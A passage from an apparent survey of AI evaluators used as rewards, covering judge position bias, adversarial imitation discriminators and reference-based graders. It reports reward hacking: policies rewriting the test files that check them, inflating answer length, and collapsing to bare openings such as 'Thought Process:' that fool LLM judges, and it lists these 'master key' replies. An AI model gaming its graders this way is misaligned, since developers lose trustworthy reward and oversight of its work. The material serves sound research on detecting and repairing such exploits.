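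Real verdicts change more gradually, so a small lead still raises an answer's chance of winning. In the log-odds model, an answer with a lead of 0.5 beats its rival 62.2 per cent of the time if the judge has no bias. With the bonus estimated for Claude Haiku 4.5, it wins 50.5 per cent of the time when the order is random. A developer would need about 740 times as many verdicts to detect this smaller advantage with the same confidence.

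Fixing the order can instead stop the policy from learning. If the policy's answer always comes first, the judge with p = 1 passes any answer less than 1 point worse than the reference. A policy whose answers are all within 1 point of the reference then gets a reward of 1 every time. No answer scores above average, so the policy learns nothing. The same happens if its answer always comes second, except that the reward is always 0.

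### Order inside the grading instructions

Grading one answer at a time means neither answer comes first, but the order of items in the instructions can still affect the score. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) studied this in rubrics, which list criteria or describe each possible score. They tested six open-weight judges on four datasets, rearranging the five score descriptions so that each appeared equally often in each place. An unbiased judge would pick the description in each place 20 per cent of the time. On news summaries, Gemma-3-27B picked the last one 31.4 per cent of the time and the first 11.5 per cent, while GPT-OSS-20B leaned towards the first.

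When a prompt listed several criteria, their order changed the scores in 58 of 60 tests. Moving a criterion changed its average score by as much as 0.80 points on a five-point scale.

These shifts can change which answer wins. Averaging scores over ten arrangements of the score descriptions, instead of using only the standard one, changed which of four answers scored highest on 15 to 41 per cent of prompts. Some of these changes may come from averages breaking ties between whole-number scores, rather than from bias. Xu and colleagues did not train a policy on the scores. A later section covers training with rubrics.

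Telling the judge to ignore the order of the score descriptions had almost no effect. Averaging its scores over ten different arrangements improved its agreement with people. Three arrangements gave 70 per cent of that improvement and five gave 87 per cent, while ten readings of the same arrangement gave only 8 per cent. It makes sense to use the same arrangements for every candidate answer, since otherwise one answer may gain points from a more favourable arrangement.

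### Remedies and what they cost

The usual remedy for pairs is to judge both orders and accept a winner only if the verdicts agree. This doubles the number of verdicts, from 15 to 30 when comparing six answers with one another. It also discards close pairs. The judge with p = 1 would still pick the better answer when its lead is 1.5, but would declare a tie when the lead is 0.5. For Claude Haiku 4.5, at most 92 of the 1,000 pairs of summaries would have a winner under this rule.

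A developer can instead average the two verdicts. In the log-odds example, this cuts the verdicts needed from 740 times the unbiased number to about 30 times, because the slot's effect cancels within each pair. But averaging compresses the differences between answers. Suppose A is 1 point better than B, B is 1 point better than C, and p is 1. Averaged over both orders, A beats B 69.0 per cent of the time and C 84.2 per cent. The Bradley-Terry formula converts these figures into leads of 0.80 and 1.67, although the second should be exactly twice the first. The ranking is still right, but no single set of scores fits all the results.

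*DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by estimating each judge's bonus for the first answer, p, alongside the scores, and shows that this doesn't require judging every pair twice. Suppose a judge sees A before B, B before C, and C before A. The differences in quality cancel, so the three log-odds in favour of the first answer add up to 3p. The method fails if the policy's answers always come first and the reference answers always second, because the bonus then can't be distinguished from a better policy.

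The researchers collected more than 410,000 verdicts from 21 judges and found that the bonus an answer got from its position varied between judges in both size and direction. They then took the five most order-sensitive judges, including Claude Haiku 4.5, and kept only 5 per cent of the verdicts in the swapped order. Scores from a model that ignored order became much worse at predicting people's choices, while scores from models that included it stayed stable. But the method needs the same competitors to be compared repeatedly. The competitors in this study were whole chat models, whereas in training each answer is usually new.

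Another option is to combine several judges. Zhang and colleagues suggest that opposing biases can cancel out, but all three of their judges favoured the answer shown second. Feng and colleagues found that panels of judges improved performance by up to 15 per cent, and that having a judge write its own rubric first reduced inconsistency by 16 per cent.

None of this removes a preference for length or layout. If a judge prefers 13 × 31 in bold type to a plain 17 × 23 in both orders, it passes the swap test and is still wrong. Swapping two answers doesn't change which one is longer, so it can't show whether the longer answer won because of its length or its content. This is a problem for Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that their model could handle differences in length in the same way as order. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) makes the general point that varying the order reveals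 the position bias, but the verdicts alone cannot reveal a bias tied to the answers themselves. A statistical correction for such a bias depends on an assumption that the researcher has put into the model. Arena's length correction, for instance, assumes that a model's long and short answers are equally good.

### When a policy could exploit the order

A policy can exploit the order of the answers if that order depends on something the policy controls. Suppose a program sorts the answers from shortest to longest, and the judge favours whichever it reads first. The policy can then gain an advantage by writing less. An agent that can edit the file listing the answers could move its own to the top.

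Retries have a similar effect even when the order is random. With p = 1, an answer 0.5 worse than its rival wins half the time. A policy that can resubmit the answer until it wins has a 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 per cent, chance of winning within three attempts.

A policy can also benefit from a slot that it didn't choose. If its answer always comes first, it can become almost 1 point worse than the reference without losing any reward. If better answers incur a penalty, for example because they are longer and the developer penalises length, training will push quality down towards that limit. And if a developer always put one model's answers in the favoured slot when collecting verdicts, a reward model trained on those verdicts can learn to prefer that model's style, which a policy can then copy.

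The policy always controls the order of material inside an answer. When the advertisements in Ai and colleagues' study carried no label, people preferred them late in the body of the answer, but seven of the eight judges preferred them after the end. A policy trained on those judges' verdicts would learn to put its advertisements after the end.

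## Telling the expert from the imitator

Most of the evaluators described so far stay fixed while a policy trains on their scores, but in adversarial imitation the evaluator keeps training too. This evaluator, called a discriminator, is a network that learns to distinguish an expert's behaviour from the policy's. The policy earns reward when the discriminator classifies its behaviour as the expert's. Recognising the expert's behaviour is often easier than reproducing it, and the easiest way to recognise it may be unrelated to the task.

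### How a discriminator becomes a reward

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced GAIL, a method for training a policy when a developer has recordings of an expert but no reward. The simplest approach is to train the policy to copy the expert's action in each recorded situation, but small errors then lead it into situations the recordings don't cover, where it makes larger ones. GAIL instead lets the policy act and compares the resulting behaviour with the expert's.

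In the version that Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) used for robot arms in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, the discriminator D reads a single observation s, such as a camera image. It returns the probability that the observation came from the expert. Its training maximises

average of ln D(s) over the expert's observations + average of ln(1 − D(s)) over the policy's observations

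and the policy's reward is

R(s) = −ln(1 − D(s))

The policy and the discriminator train in alternation. If an observation is three times as common in the expert's recordings as in the policy's behaviour, the best possible discriminator gives it a D of 3 / (3 + 1), or 0.75. An observation with D = 0.5 earns a reward of 0.69, and one with D = 0.9 earns 2.30, so the reward favours whatever the expert does more often than the policy. Once the policy behaves identically to the expert, the best discriminator returns 0.5 for everything.

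### Cues that the robot cannot change

A camera image shows how the robot arm is moving, but also how bright the scene is and where the objects started. Early in training the arm moves clumsily, so the discriminator can recognise the expert by movement. As the policy improves, its movements look more like the expert's, and the discriminator can no longer use movement to tell the two apart. If the expert's recordings are brighter, it can still use brightness, and it comes to rely on that. The robot can't change the lighting, so its reward depends less and less on what it does.

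If movement and lighting vary independently, the log-odds that an image came from the expert are the sum of a movement term and a lighting term. Suppose the movement term is 0 for a good lift and −2 for a clumsy one. With no difference in lighting, the rewards are 0.69 and 0.13. If the lighting term is −5 for every image the policy produces, the rewards fall to 0.0067 and 0.0009. The good lift still scores higher, but the difference is about a hundred times smaller, and errors in the discriminator can easily outweigh it. Unlike a judge's order bias, which shuffling spreads evenly over good and bad answers, the lighting cue counts against every image the policy produces.

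Żołna and colleagues showed the problem on simulated robot arms, with 100 demonstrations of each task by people steering the arm. In one task, the arm had to lift a red cube and scored one point for each step in which the task was solved, up to 200 per episode. They then added a blue and a green block that were irrelevant to the task. The table gives the best average score in the first 12 hours of training.

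| Method | Cube alone | Cube and two extra blocks |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL with early stopping | about 165 | about 30 |
| TRAIL, the researchers' method | about 155 | about 180 |

Early stopping ends an episode once the policy seems to be succeeding. This keeps successes rare in the policy's data, so the discriminator can still use success to identify the expert. Early stopping was not enough when the extra blocks were present, because the discriminator had memorised their starting positions in all 100 demonstrations.

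Two checks support this explanation. GAIL did much better when the researchers started the policy's episodes from the demonstrators' block positions. They also tested the discriminator on 25 new human demonstrations, and it classified them as the policy's work, although it gave the demonstrations it had trained on probabilities close to 1. A perfect imitator would have been rejected too, unless it happened to start from a memorised position.

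In another experiment, the expert's gripper was a different colour from the policy's. GAIL's performance fell, even though the researchers had randomly varied the brightness, contrast and saturation of the training images. TRAIL did better than the human demonstrators.

### Unlearning the irrelevant cues

TRAIL relies on the first ten frames of each episode. Hardly any of the task has happened by then, so whatever separates the expert's early frames from the policy's must be irrelevant. If G is the discriminator's objective from above, TRAIL maximises

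G(ordinary frames) − G(early frames)

The second term applies only while the discriminator classifies at least half of the early frames correctly. It pushes the discriminator to stop using whatever features distinguish the expert's early frames from the imitator's. The method doesn't require a list of irrelevant features, but it does require observations that contain only irrelevant features. Frames of a robot moving at random worked about as well as early frames.

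The method worked only with the random changes to the images. Without them, TRAIL's score with the extra blocks fell from about 180 to about 10. The method would also miss a cue that appears only later in an episode.

*Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (Ovinnikov and Buhmann, 2023) penalises the discriminator for using features whose link to the expert changes between settings, for example from one expert to another. On a simulated four-legged robot, this raised GAIL's average score from 2,163 to 4,291, close to the expert's 4,304, although scores varied widely. Results were mixed in a simple navigation task, where ordinary GAIL beat every penalised version when the discriminator was updated twice per round.

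### What an image generator controls

GAIL adapts an idea from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator makes images and a discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. Żołna and colleagues point out that the generator controls everything the discriminator sees in the generated images. If real photographs are brighter, the generator can brighten its images, and the discriminator then has to find another difference.

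The generator also gets more guidance than a GAIL policy, which receives only a reward. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) explains that a GAN computes the generator's updates by working backwards through the discriminator, which shows how changes to an image would affect the score.

Updating the evaluator changes which cues do the most harm. While a reward model stays fixed, the policy can keep exploiting a cue it can easily change, such as length, and cues it cannot change mostly add error. When a discriminator keeps learning, easily changed cues become less useful to it as the policy copies them, so it relies more on the cues the policy can never copy.

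A language model is more like the image generator than the robot, because it writes every word of the answer the discriminator reads. Regular updates should therefore help.

### Freezing the discriminator

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) compared a frozen discriminator with an updated one. Despite the paper's title, the "experts" were 4,000 answers by GPT-5.1, half written for adults and half for children. The researchers first trained a 3-billion-parameter model to copy these answers, then used reinforcement learning with a KL penalty and the reward ln D.

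Each audience has its own discriminator, which takes only eight numbers as input: an answer's length, its helpfulness and harmlessness as scored by another language model, and five measures of its topic. Each discriminator is a weighted sum of these numbers, their squares and their products, so anyone can inspect what it rewards. The policy's answers grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens. In the frozen discriminator for adults, the two terms that depend only on length multiply the odds of "expert" by about ten for that increase.

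| | Frozen | Updated |
|---|---|---|
| Average length early in training (tokens) | 574 | 553 |
| Average length at the end (tokens) | 1,480 | 648 |
| Expert's answer scores higher than the policy's (%) | 8 | 54 |
| Win rate against the original model (%) | 58.1 | 85.8 |

The expert answers averaged 532 tokens. By the end of training, the frozen discriminator nearly always rated the policy's answers as more expert-like than the expert's, a clear sign of reward hacking. An LLM judge compared each pair in both orders to determine the win rates. The policy's win rate was already 79.0 per cent before reinforcement learning, so training against the frozen discriminator made the policy worse.

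Removing length from the features worked almost as well as updating the discriminator. Without length, the win rates were 83.7 per cent with a frozen discriminator and 84.6 with an updated one. But updating doesn't require knowing in advance which cue the policy will exploit. The large increase in length occurred only in the policy that had first learned to copy the expert. When the researchers started from the original model, the win rates were 67.0 per cent with a frozen discriminator and 72.1 with an updated one.

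In a separate check, a discriminator given only length and topic produced scores that correlated with length at 0.92 or higher, but the researchers did not train a policy against it.

Updating kept the policy close to the expert in length, but a measure of the overall distance between their features roughly tripled during training, from 0.0075 to 0.0236. The judge still preferred the resulting answers. The policy may have improved in ways that made it less like the expert, or the judge may have been biased towards a particular style.

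### Adding a discriminator to a program's verdict

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, use a discriminator to make up for what a checking program misses. In their method, VARL, the reward is

(1 if the program passes the answer, otherwise 0) × D

One of their tests is a number puzzle in which the policy returns both its solution and the file of tests that will check it. The policy is supposed to leave the tests alone, but it can pass by rewriting them. Policies trained only on the program's pass-or-fail result rewrote the tests in more than 96 per cent of cases, even with a KL penalty. With VARL the rate was 1 per cent, and the share of puzzles the policy actually solved rose from 20 to 60 per cent. Cheating increased briefly around step 30, then faded. The researchers suggest that the discriminator learned to recognise it once it became common.

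The demonstrations came from another language model, and about 10 per cent of them also cheated. An ideal discriminator judges an answer by how often its kind appears among the demonstrations and among the policy's answers. If half of the policy's passing answers cheat, it gives a cheating answer a probability of 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5), or 0.17, of being a demonstration. If only 1 per cent cheat, that probability is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.01), or 0.91. The discriminator therefore pushes the policy towards the demonstrators' rate of cheating, not towards zero. The policy may have ended up below that rate partly because it rarely cheated to begin with.

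*Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (Wu, Brade and colleagues, 2025) found a similar benefit in music. The researchers trained a policy to play chords to a live melody. When they rewarded it for harmony, it repeated a few safe chords, even with a KL penalty. Adding a discriminator trained on real chord sequences restored variety without losing harmony. Twelve experienced musicians felt that the new system adapted faster and gave them more control than an earlier one trained for harmony.

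### A judge as the only reward

Damani and colleagues also tried the discriminator's score without the program's verdict. The policy learned to fix bugs with small edits, as people do, but did not fix more of them. Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, got a much better result from a similar reward. Their method, RAL, trains a separate language model to estimate the probability that an answer comes from a set of reference answers. This judge does not see the policy's reasoning, and its estimate is the reward for any properly formatted answer.

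The table shows the percentage of correct answers on new questions, with the judge's size in billions of parameters.

| Task | Program's verdict as reward | Smaller judge | Larger judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply two four-digit numbers | 93.8 | 86.1 (0.6) | 94.9 (4) |
| Number puzzle in code | 85.8 | 71.8 (1.7) | 87.8 (32) |
| Work out a molecule's formula | 67.9 | 77.3 (8) | 81.6 (32) |

Bou and colleagues trained RAL for longer than the policies that learned from the program, so training with the judge isn't necessarily as efficient. Training the policy to copy the reference answers reached 94.5 per cent on the chemistry task but only 0.5 per cent on multiplication.

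The researchers think that superficial cues form a kind of curriculum. Once the policy has copied them, the judge has to find subtler differences. In multiplication, a judge might first reject products with the wrong number of digits, then those with the wrong last digit. After that, little is left to detect except arithmetic errors. The judge's scores also tended to be higher for answers closer to the right one. The policy can therefore learn from these scores even when every attempt is wrong, which it couldn't do with a program that returns only pass or fail.

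Open-ended writing is different because an answer can match the references in every visible way and still be untrue. In the hardest test, the policy wrote grant abstracts for the US National Institutes of Health from the titles alone. Biomedical researchers saw each abstract beside a real one and mistook the real one for the generated one 55 per cent of the time, up from 44 per cent before training. The later abstracts based their hypotheses on preliminary findings, although the policy had been given none. Real abstracts describe such findings, so inventing them makes an abstract more convincing, and the judge cannot check them.

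A frozen judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, did badly at a related task, in which the policy had to write abstracts like those in a biomedical collection without being told the subject. The judge was told the collection was biomedical and compared each abstract with a real one. The reward rose steadily, but 125 of the final 128 abstracts were about microplastics and Pacific oysters. With RAL, nearly all the abstracts became biomedical, and they ended up about as varied as before training. The two judges were different models and graded in different ways, so updating the judge may not explain the whole difference.

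### Keeping the two networks in balance

A discriminator that becomes too accurate gives all of the policy's answers almost the same low reward. One that becomes too confident in the policy's favour can give very large rewards, because the reward −ln(1 − D) has no upper limit. It reaches 6.9 when D is 0.999. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey, describes how such spikes make training unstable. VARL and RAL use D itself as the reward, which caps it at 1.

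| Study | What the researchers did to steady training | What they report |
|---|---|---|
| Wiliński and colleagues | Refitted the discriminator on a mix of old and recent answers | No instability |
| Damani and colleagues | Capped the reward and, for stories, showed the discriminator summaries | Instability reduced but not eliminated |
| Bou and colleagues | Skipped updates when the judge was too accurate; for grants, also replayed old answers and averaged the judge's weights | Repeated drops and recoveries on the grant task |
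| Wu and colleagues | After a warm-up, updated the discriminator only when the policy's reward from it was high | Less oscillation and steady growth in reward |

Damani and colleagues' work on stories shows that an easy cue can destabilize training instead of fading. When their discriminator read whole stories, it relied heavily on length, and the length of the policy's stories swung up and down. Training was steadier when the discriminator read short descriptions of plot, style and tone. Wiliński and colleagues restrict their discriminator even further, to eight numbers, which may be why they saw no instability. The drawback is that a discriminator can't teach the policy anything its inputs leave out.

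Steady training does not guarantee good imitation. In *KlaskTron-IL* (2026), a benchmark based on a game with a peg and a ball, GAIL trained without numerical problems but played poorly. Its discriminator was right only 55 to 60 per cent of the time, so a discriminator can be close to guessing even when the policy imitates the expert badly. In *TAD* (2026), which trains robot policies, a set of changes made the discriminator less overconfident, but the robot's success rate stayed at about 26 per cent. A reward of random noise briefly produced a success rate of 42 per cent during training, so a temporary peak is poor evidence that a discriminator is helping the policy learn.

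### An artifact that a classifier can detect

Training data can also contain a shortcut that would help the policy choose correct answers. Xin (2026), in *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut*, looked for one in GooseReason-0.7M, a collection of 700,000 multiple-choice questions. For each question, the dataset's makers removed a passage from a real document to serve as the right answer and had a language model write the wrong ones. A policy could therefore try to pick the option that looks least machine-written.

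Xin first trained a classifier on five surface statistics, such as the share of rare words. The classifier ranked a right option above a wrong one 56 per cent of the time, slightly better than guessing. On code questions it did worse than guessing. In all ten code questions that Xin inspected, the wrong options were copies of the right one with a single small change, so their surface statistics differed little.

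Xin then trained one policy on the original questions and another on versions in which a language model had reworded every option. Both had 1.7 billion parameters and earned reward for choosing the right letter. The decisive test used reworded questions with one wrong option put back into its original wording. If the first policy had learned to use the artifact, this change should have lowered its accuracy more than the second policy's.

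| Policy trained on | Original questions (%) | All options reworded (%) | One wrong option restored (%) | Drop after restoring (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 28.3 | 21.2 | 19.1 | 2.1 |
| Reworded questions | 29.9 | 23.3 | 20.7 | 2.7 |

The drop was no larger for the policy trained on the original questions. Xin concludes that an artifact can be detectable without the policy learning to exploit it, at least with this amount of training. Each policy was trained only once, for 60 steps, on one collection, and Xin warns that longer training might give a different result.

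The accuracies are a further reason for caution. On the reworded questions, both policies scored below the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options. They had learned so little that the experiment could hardly show what they would rely on after successful training. With 900 test questions, each accuracy also has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, which is larger than the difference between the two drops in accuracy.

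Exploiting the artifact would also have done little to improve a policy's accuracy. If the classifier's scores are normally distributed, a policy that always chose the most human-looking option would be right about 31 per cent of the time. A stronger test would use an artifact that improves accuracy more and train the policies until they answered well above chance.

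## Graders that hold the answer key

An evaluator can also have an easier job because it has the correct answer. It receives a question, a reference answer and the policy's response, and returns yes if the response agrees with the reference and no otherwise. The policy, which sees only the question, gets a reward of 1 for a yes and 0 for a no. If the task is to factor 391 and the reference is 17 × 23, the evaluator only has to compare the final answer in the response with the reference, instead of factoring 391 itself.

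A program can compare answers with the key when they have a fixed form, but programs often reject correct answers written in an unexpected way. In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 per cent of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. Developers therefore often use a language model, which can recognise that "23 × 17" and "the factors are 17 and 23" both match the reference.

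### A policy that stopped answering

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered a weakness in such judges when a training run collapsed. They were training Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 30,000 questions, with the much larger Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. The smaller model's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. When it was tested on 5,000 other questions after training, 94 per cent of its replies consisted only of "Thought Process:". Most of the rest were openings such as "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge accepted about 90 per cent of these replies, even though it had the correct answers. This exploit emerged from ordinary training, whereas the constant reply that wins AlpacaEval comparisons was a deliberate attack.

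The trick was probably easy to find, because real answers often begin with such phrases and the policy only had to stop there. If it did so once in a thousand answers, about 120 of the run's 120,000 answers (four per question) would be bare openings even if the policy never changed. The KL penalty would not prevent the policy from switching entirely to bare openings. A policy that always stopped after the opening would have a KL distance of ln 1,000, or about 6.9, and the run's β was 0.01, so the penalty would be about 0.07 points. If real answers passed half the time and bare openings passed nine times in ten, switching would gain 0.4 points, ignoring the run's rescaling of rewards.

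### Ten replies without an answer

Zhao and colleagues then sent a range of judges ten fixed replies, which they call master keys. Four were a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The others were "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step." and the word "Solution" in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. None contains an answer, so whenever a judge marks one correct, the result is a false positive.

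The questions came from two general collections, Multi-subject RLVR and NaturalReasoning, and three mathematical ones: GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (harder school problems) and AIME (contest problems). The table shows the percentage of empty replies that each judge accepted. The last column gives the highest rate for a single reply on a single collection.

| Judge | Multi-subject | Natural-Reasoning | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | Average | Highest |
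|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 66.2 | 76.6 | 83.4 | 87.7 | 89.1 | 80.6 | 95.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 55.0 | 83.0 | 79.1 | 85.6 | 82.0 | 76.9 | 92.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4 | 62.3 | 87.6 | 78.7 | 54.0 | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | 10.4 | 20.2 | 21.5 | 17.5 | 3.6 | 14.6 | 53.6 |
| Omni-Judge | 19.6 | 16.1 | 8.5 | 23.4 | 3.7 | 14.3 | 54.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0 | 15.2 | 12.8 | 22.1 | 3.9 | 12.6 | 31.0 |
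| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7 | 2.6 | 4.7 | 25.6 | 28.2 | 12.4 | 57.7 |
| General-Verifier | 4.6 | 6.1 | 9.4 | 13.8 | 14.7 | 9.7 | 87.0 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.9 | 4.8 | 17.6 | 6.3 | 0.4 | 6.0 | 37.3 |
| Multi-sub RM | 0.1 | 5.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 11.5 |

Other researchers trained Omni-Judge, General-Verifier and Multi-sub RM to grade answers against a reference. Multi-sub RM did best by far. Among the general-purpose models, o1 wrongly accepted the fewest replies on average, but it accepted "Let's solve this problem step by step." for 37.3 per cent of the GSM8K questions. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly every empty reply to the multi-subject questions but accepted a blank space for 57.7 per cent of the MATH problems.

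An ordinary accuracy test would have missed this. On real responses, Qwen2.5-72B agreed with human graders at a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Real responses nearly always contain an answer, so such a test seldom checks whether a judge notices when one is missing.

The commercial judges in the table date from 2024 and 2025. Gupta and Joshi, whose review covers work up to September 2026, still rely on these rates, so it is unclear how current models would do.

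### Larger judges, reasoning and voting

Judges don't become steadily safer with size. In the Qwen2.5 family, the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, accepted the fewest empty replies, but its verdicts on real answers barely agreed with anyone else's. False positives rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. This pattern comes from one model family. The two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, had similar false positive rates.

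Zhao and colleagues also had judges reason in writing before each verdict, and took the majority of five verdicts. This reduced the average rate for Qwen2.5-72B from 66.8 to 50.9 per cent but raised it for Qwen2.5-7B from 12.6 to 40.4. On GSM8K, the smaller model's rate rose from 12.8 to 87.6 per cent. Both Llama models improved on most collections. The researchers introduced reasoning and voting together, so the results don't separate their effects. Voting can raise the rate, because it makes the more likely verdict even more likely. If a judge accepts an empty reply 80 per cent of the time, and its verdicts are independent, a majority of five accepts it 94 per cent of the time.

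Removing the question from the prompt worked much better. Given only the response and the reference, Qwen2.5-72B accepted no empty replies on GSM8K or AIME and 2.8 per cent on MATH. On NaturalReasoning, it still accepted 50.1 per cent, down from 62.3. Many open-ended questions also can't be graded this way, because whether two answers mean the same thing depends on the question.

### Is the judge solving the problem itself?

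Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges solve the question themselves, compare the reference with their own solution, and return yes because the two match, without using the policy's response. They sometimes saw Claude 4 Sonnet do this in writing, but rarely saw other models do it. The improvement from removing the question fits this explanation, since a judge can't solve a question it hasn't seen. But it would also fit any other explanation in which the question distracts the judge from the response, and Zhao and colleagues present it as only a partial test.

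If judges accept empty replies because they solve the questions themselves, they should accept more of them on questions they can answer correctly. Qwen2.5-72B, GPT-4o and o1 accepted more on school arithmetic than on contest problems, but Claude 4 Sonnet accepted more on contest problems. Llama-3-8B accepted 82 per cent of empty replies to contest problems, most of which are far too hard for it. The explanation may therefore hold for only some judges.

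A more direct experiment would combine an empty response with a wrong reference. If the judge solves the problem itself, it would return no because its answer would differ from the reference. It would still return yes if it treats the reference, which comes just after the response in the prompt, as the end of the response.

### Training a judge to reject openings

To fix the weakness, the researchers added new examples to the 160,000 graded answers used to train Multi-sub RM. They had GPT-4o-mini write new solutions to 20,000 of the questions, kept only the first sentence of each and labelled it "no". A typical example was a statement that solving the problem required finding two sets and their intersection. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on the combined data and called the results Master-RMs.

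The two Master-RMs accepted 0.1 and 0.8 per cent of the empty replies on average, although none of the ten replies had appeared in their training data. Their agreement with human graders on real answers stayed high, at 0.90 and 0.87. Most of the improvement probably came from the original 160,000 answers. Qwen2.5-7B accepted 12.6 per cent of empty replies before any such training, and 1.1 per cent after training on those answers alone, a version called Multi-sub RM. The trained graders also used a different prompt, which may account for part of the difference.

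Gupta and Joshi point out that Zhao and colleagues tested this repair only on fixed replies and did not train a policy against it. The added examples also cover only the beginnings of solutions. Phrases from the end of a solution, such as a claim that the result has been double-checked, might still fool a Master-RM, and Zhao and colleagues leave these for future work.

Gupta and Joshi describe a similar repair that Li, Wu and Liu's *AdvJudge-Zero* did test in training. Against an unrepaired judge, the policy collapsed in five of ten runs on MATH, mostly into empty replies. The researchers then searched for short strings that fooled the judge and fine-tuned it to reject them. This prevented all eight collapses seen on two collections. A new search still found strings that the repaired judges accepted 8.75 to 31 per cent of the time.

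Whether a policy will exploit such a string depends on how often the policy already writes it and how reliably the grader rewards it. In another study in the review, *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira and colleagues planted flaws in a checker for arithmetic problems. When the checker accepted wrong answers containing the word "python", the policy's accuracy ended at 0.6 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent with a sound checker. The policy did not learn to exploit a flaw that worked only half the time.

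### What the key adds

A key can still be useful despite these failures. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) compared LLM judges with and without one. They had financial professionals write 160 questions with reference answers, and added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions, and human graders marked each answer as correct or incorrect. The researchers then gave the judges pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer and asked which was correct.

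When GPT-4o graded with reference answers it had written itself, its agreement with human graders had a kappa of 0.86 on questions it had answered correctly, but only 0.16 on those it had got wrong. A human-written reference restored much of the agreement on the same questions, so difficulty alone can't explain the drop, though hard questions may also be harder to grade for other reasons. With human-written references, the small Qwen2.5-7B graded better than GPT-4o did without them.

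The judge's advantage therefore came mostly from the key. Davidson and colleagues found that models could often verify facts they could not produce, but on these finance and reasoning questions, a judge without a key was reliable mainly on those it could answer itself. GPT-4o answered 68 per cent of the finance questions correctly. Without a key, it would grade a policy of similar ability least reliably on the questions where the policy most needed correcting.

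### When the key is wrong

The answer key has to be correct, and often it isn't. Krumdick and colleagues checked the reference answers GPT-4 had written for the 40 MT-Bench questions and found wrong answers or invalid reasoning in 15 of them. Gupta and Joshi report errors in 11 per cent of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a widely used programming benchmark.

In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had five models mark GPT-3.5's answers to 1,151 physics questions from school exams and university textbooks. The models were given no solution, the correct solution or a false one. A language model made the false solutions by changing the correct ones, for example by flipping a sign or multiplying a value by ten. The table shows the average difference from the human mark, as a percentage of the marks available.

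| Marker | No solution | Correct solution | False solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9.2 | 7.0 | 21.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 12.0 | 6.5 | 24.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.5 | 11.2 | 36.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 13.1 | 8.3 | 38.1 |
| Grok 4.1 | 11.2 | 10.1 | 38.4 |

Every model marked worse with a false solution than with none. Answers that human markers had given full marks lost about 29 to 60 per cent of those marks on average, depending on the model. The models were partly following instructions, since the prompt told them to compare each answer with the solution and to be strict. A judge that overruled the key whenever the two disagreed would lose the key's benefit on questions it can't answer itself.

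The false solutions had less effect on the order of the marks. The rank correlation between Claude Opus 4.5's marks and the human marks was 0.89 with correct solutions and 0.72 with false ones. This offers limited reassurance for training, because the study had only one answer per question. The correlation therefore mainly reflects how answers to different questions were ranked, whereas reinforcement learning often compares several answers to the same question.

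Suppose the answer key wrongly factors 391 as 13 × 31. A judge that follows the key rejects the correct answer, 17 × 23, along with almost every wrong answer. If every attempt scores 0, the policy learns nothing from the question. If the policy sometimes writes 13 × 31 itself, training makes that mistake more common.

Experiments that Gupta and Joshi review fit this reasoning. Zhu and Kang, in *Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, replaced correct keys with the model's own wrong answers. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when they replaced a tenth of the keys and by 9.8 when they replaced them all. Progress on such tests is weak evidence that the key was right, because in another study Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on one benchmark from random rewards, compared with 29.1 from correct ones.

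### When the key leaves out correct answers

Some questions have several correct answers. If the task is to name a factor of 391 greater than 1, then 17, 23 and 391 are all right. A key that lists only 17 contains no errors, but a judge that follows it will reject two correct answers out of three. Researchers often score such a list by its F1, which combines precision (the share of listed answers that are correct) and recall (the share of correct answers that are listed):

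F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here precision is 1 and recall is 1/3, so F1 is 0.5.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Judging Is Not Enumerating* that language models judge single answers much better than they write complete answer keys. In one task, models saw a list of 15 words and a rule, such as containing a double letter. They either judged the words one at a time or listed all that fit. As the Qwen2.5 models grew from 3 to 72 billion parameters, their F1 rose from 0.60 to 0.77 for judging and from 0.26 to 0.48 for listing. When the researchers asked for a short program that applied the rule, F1 was about 0.99, so the models understood the rule but failed to list everything it covered.

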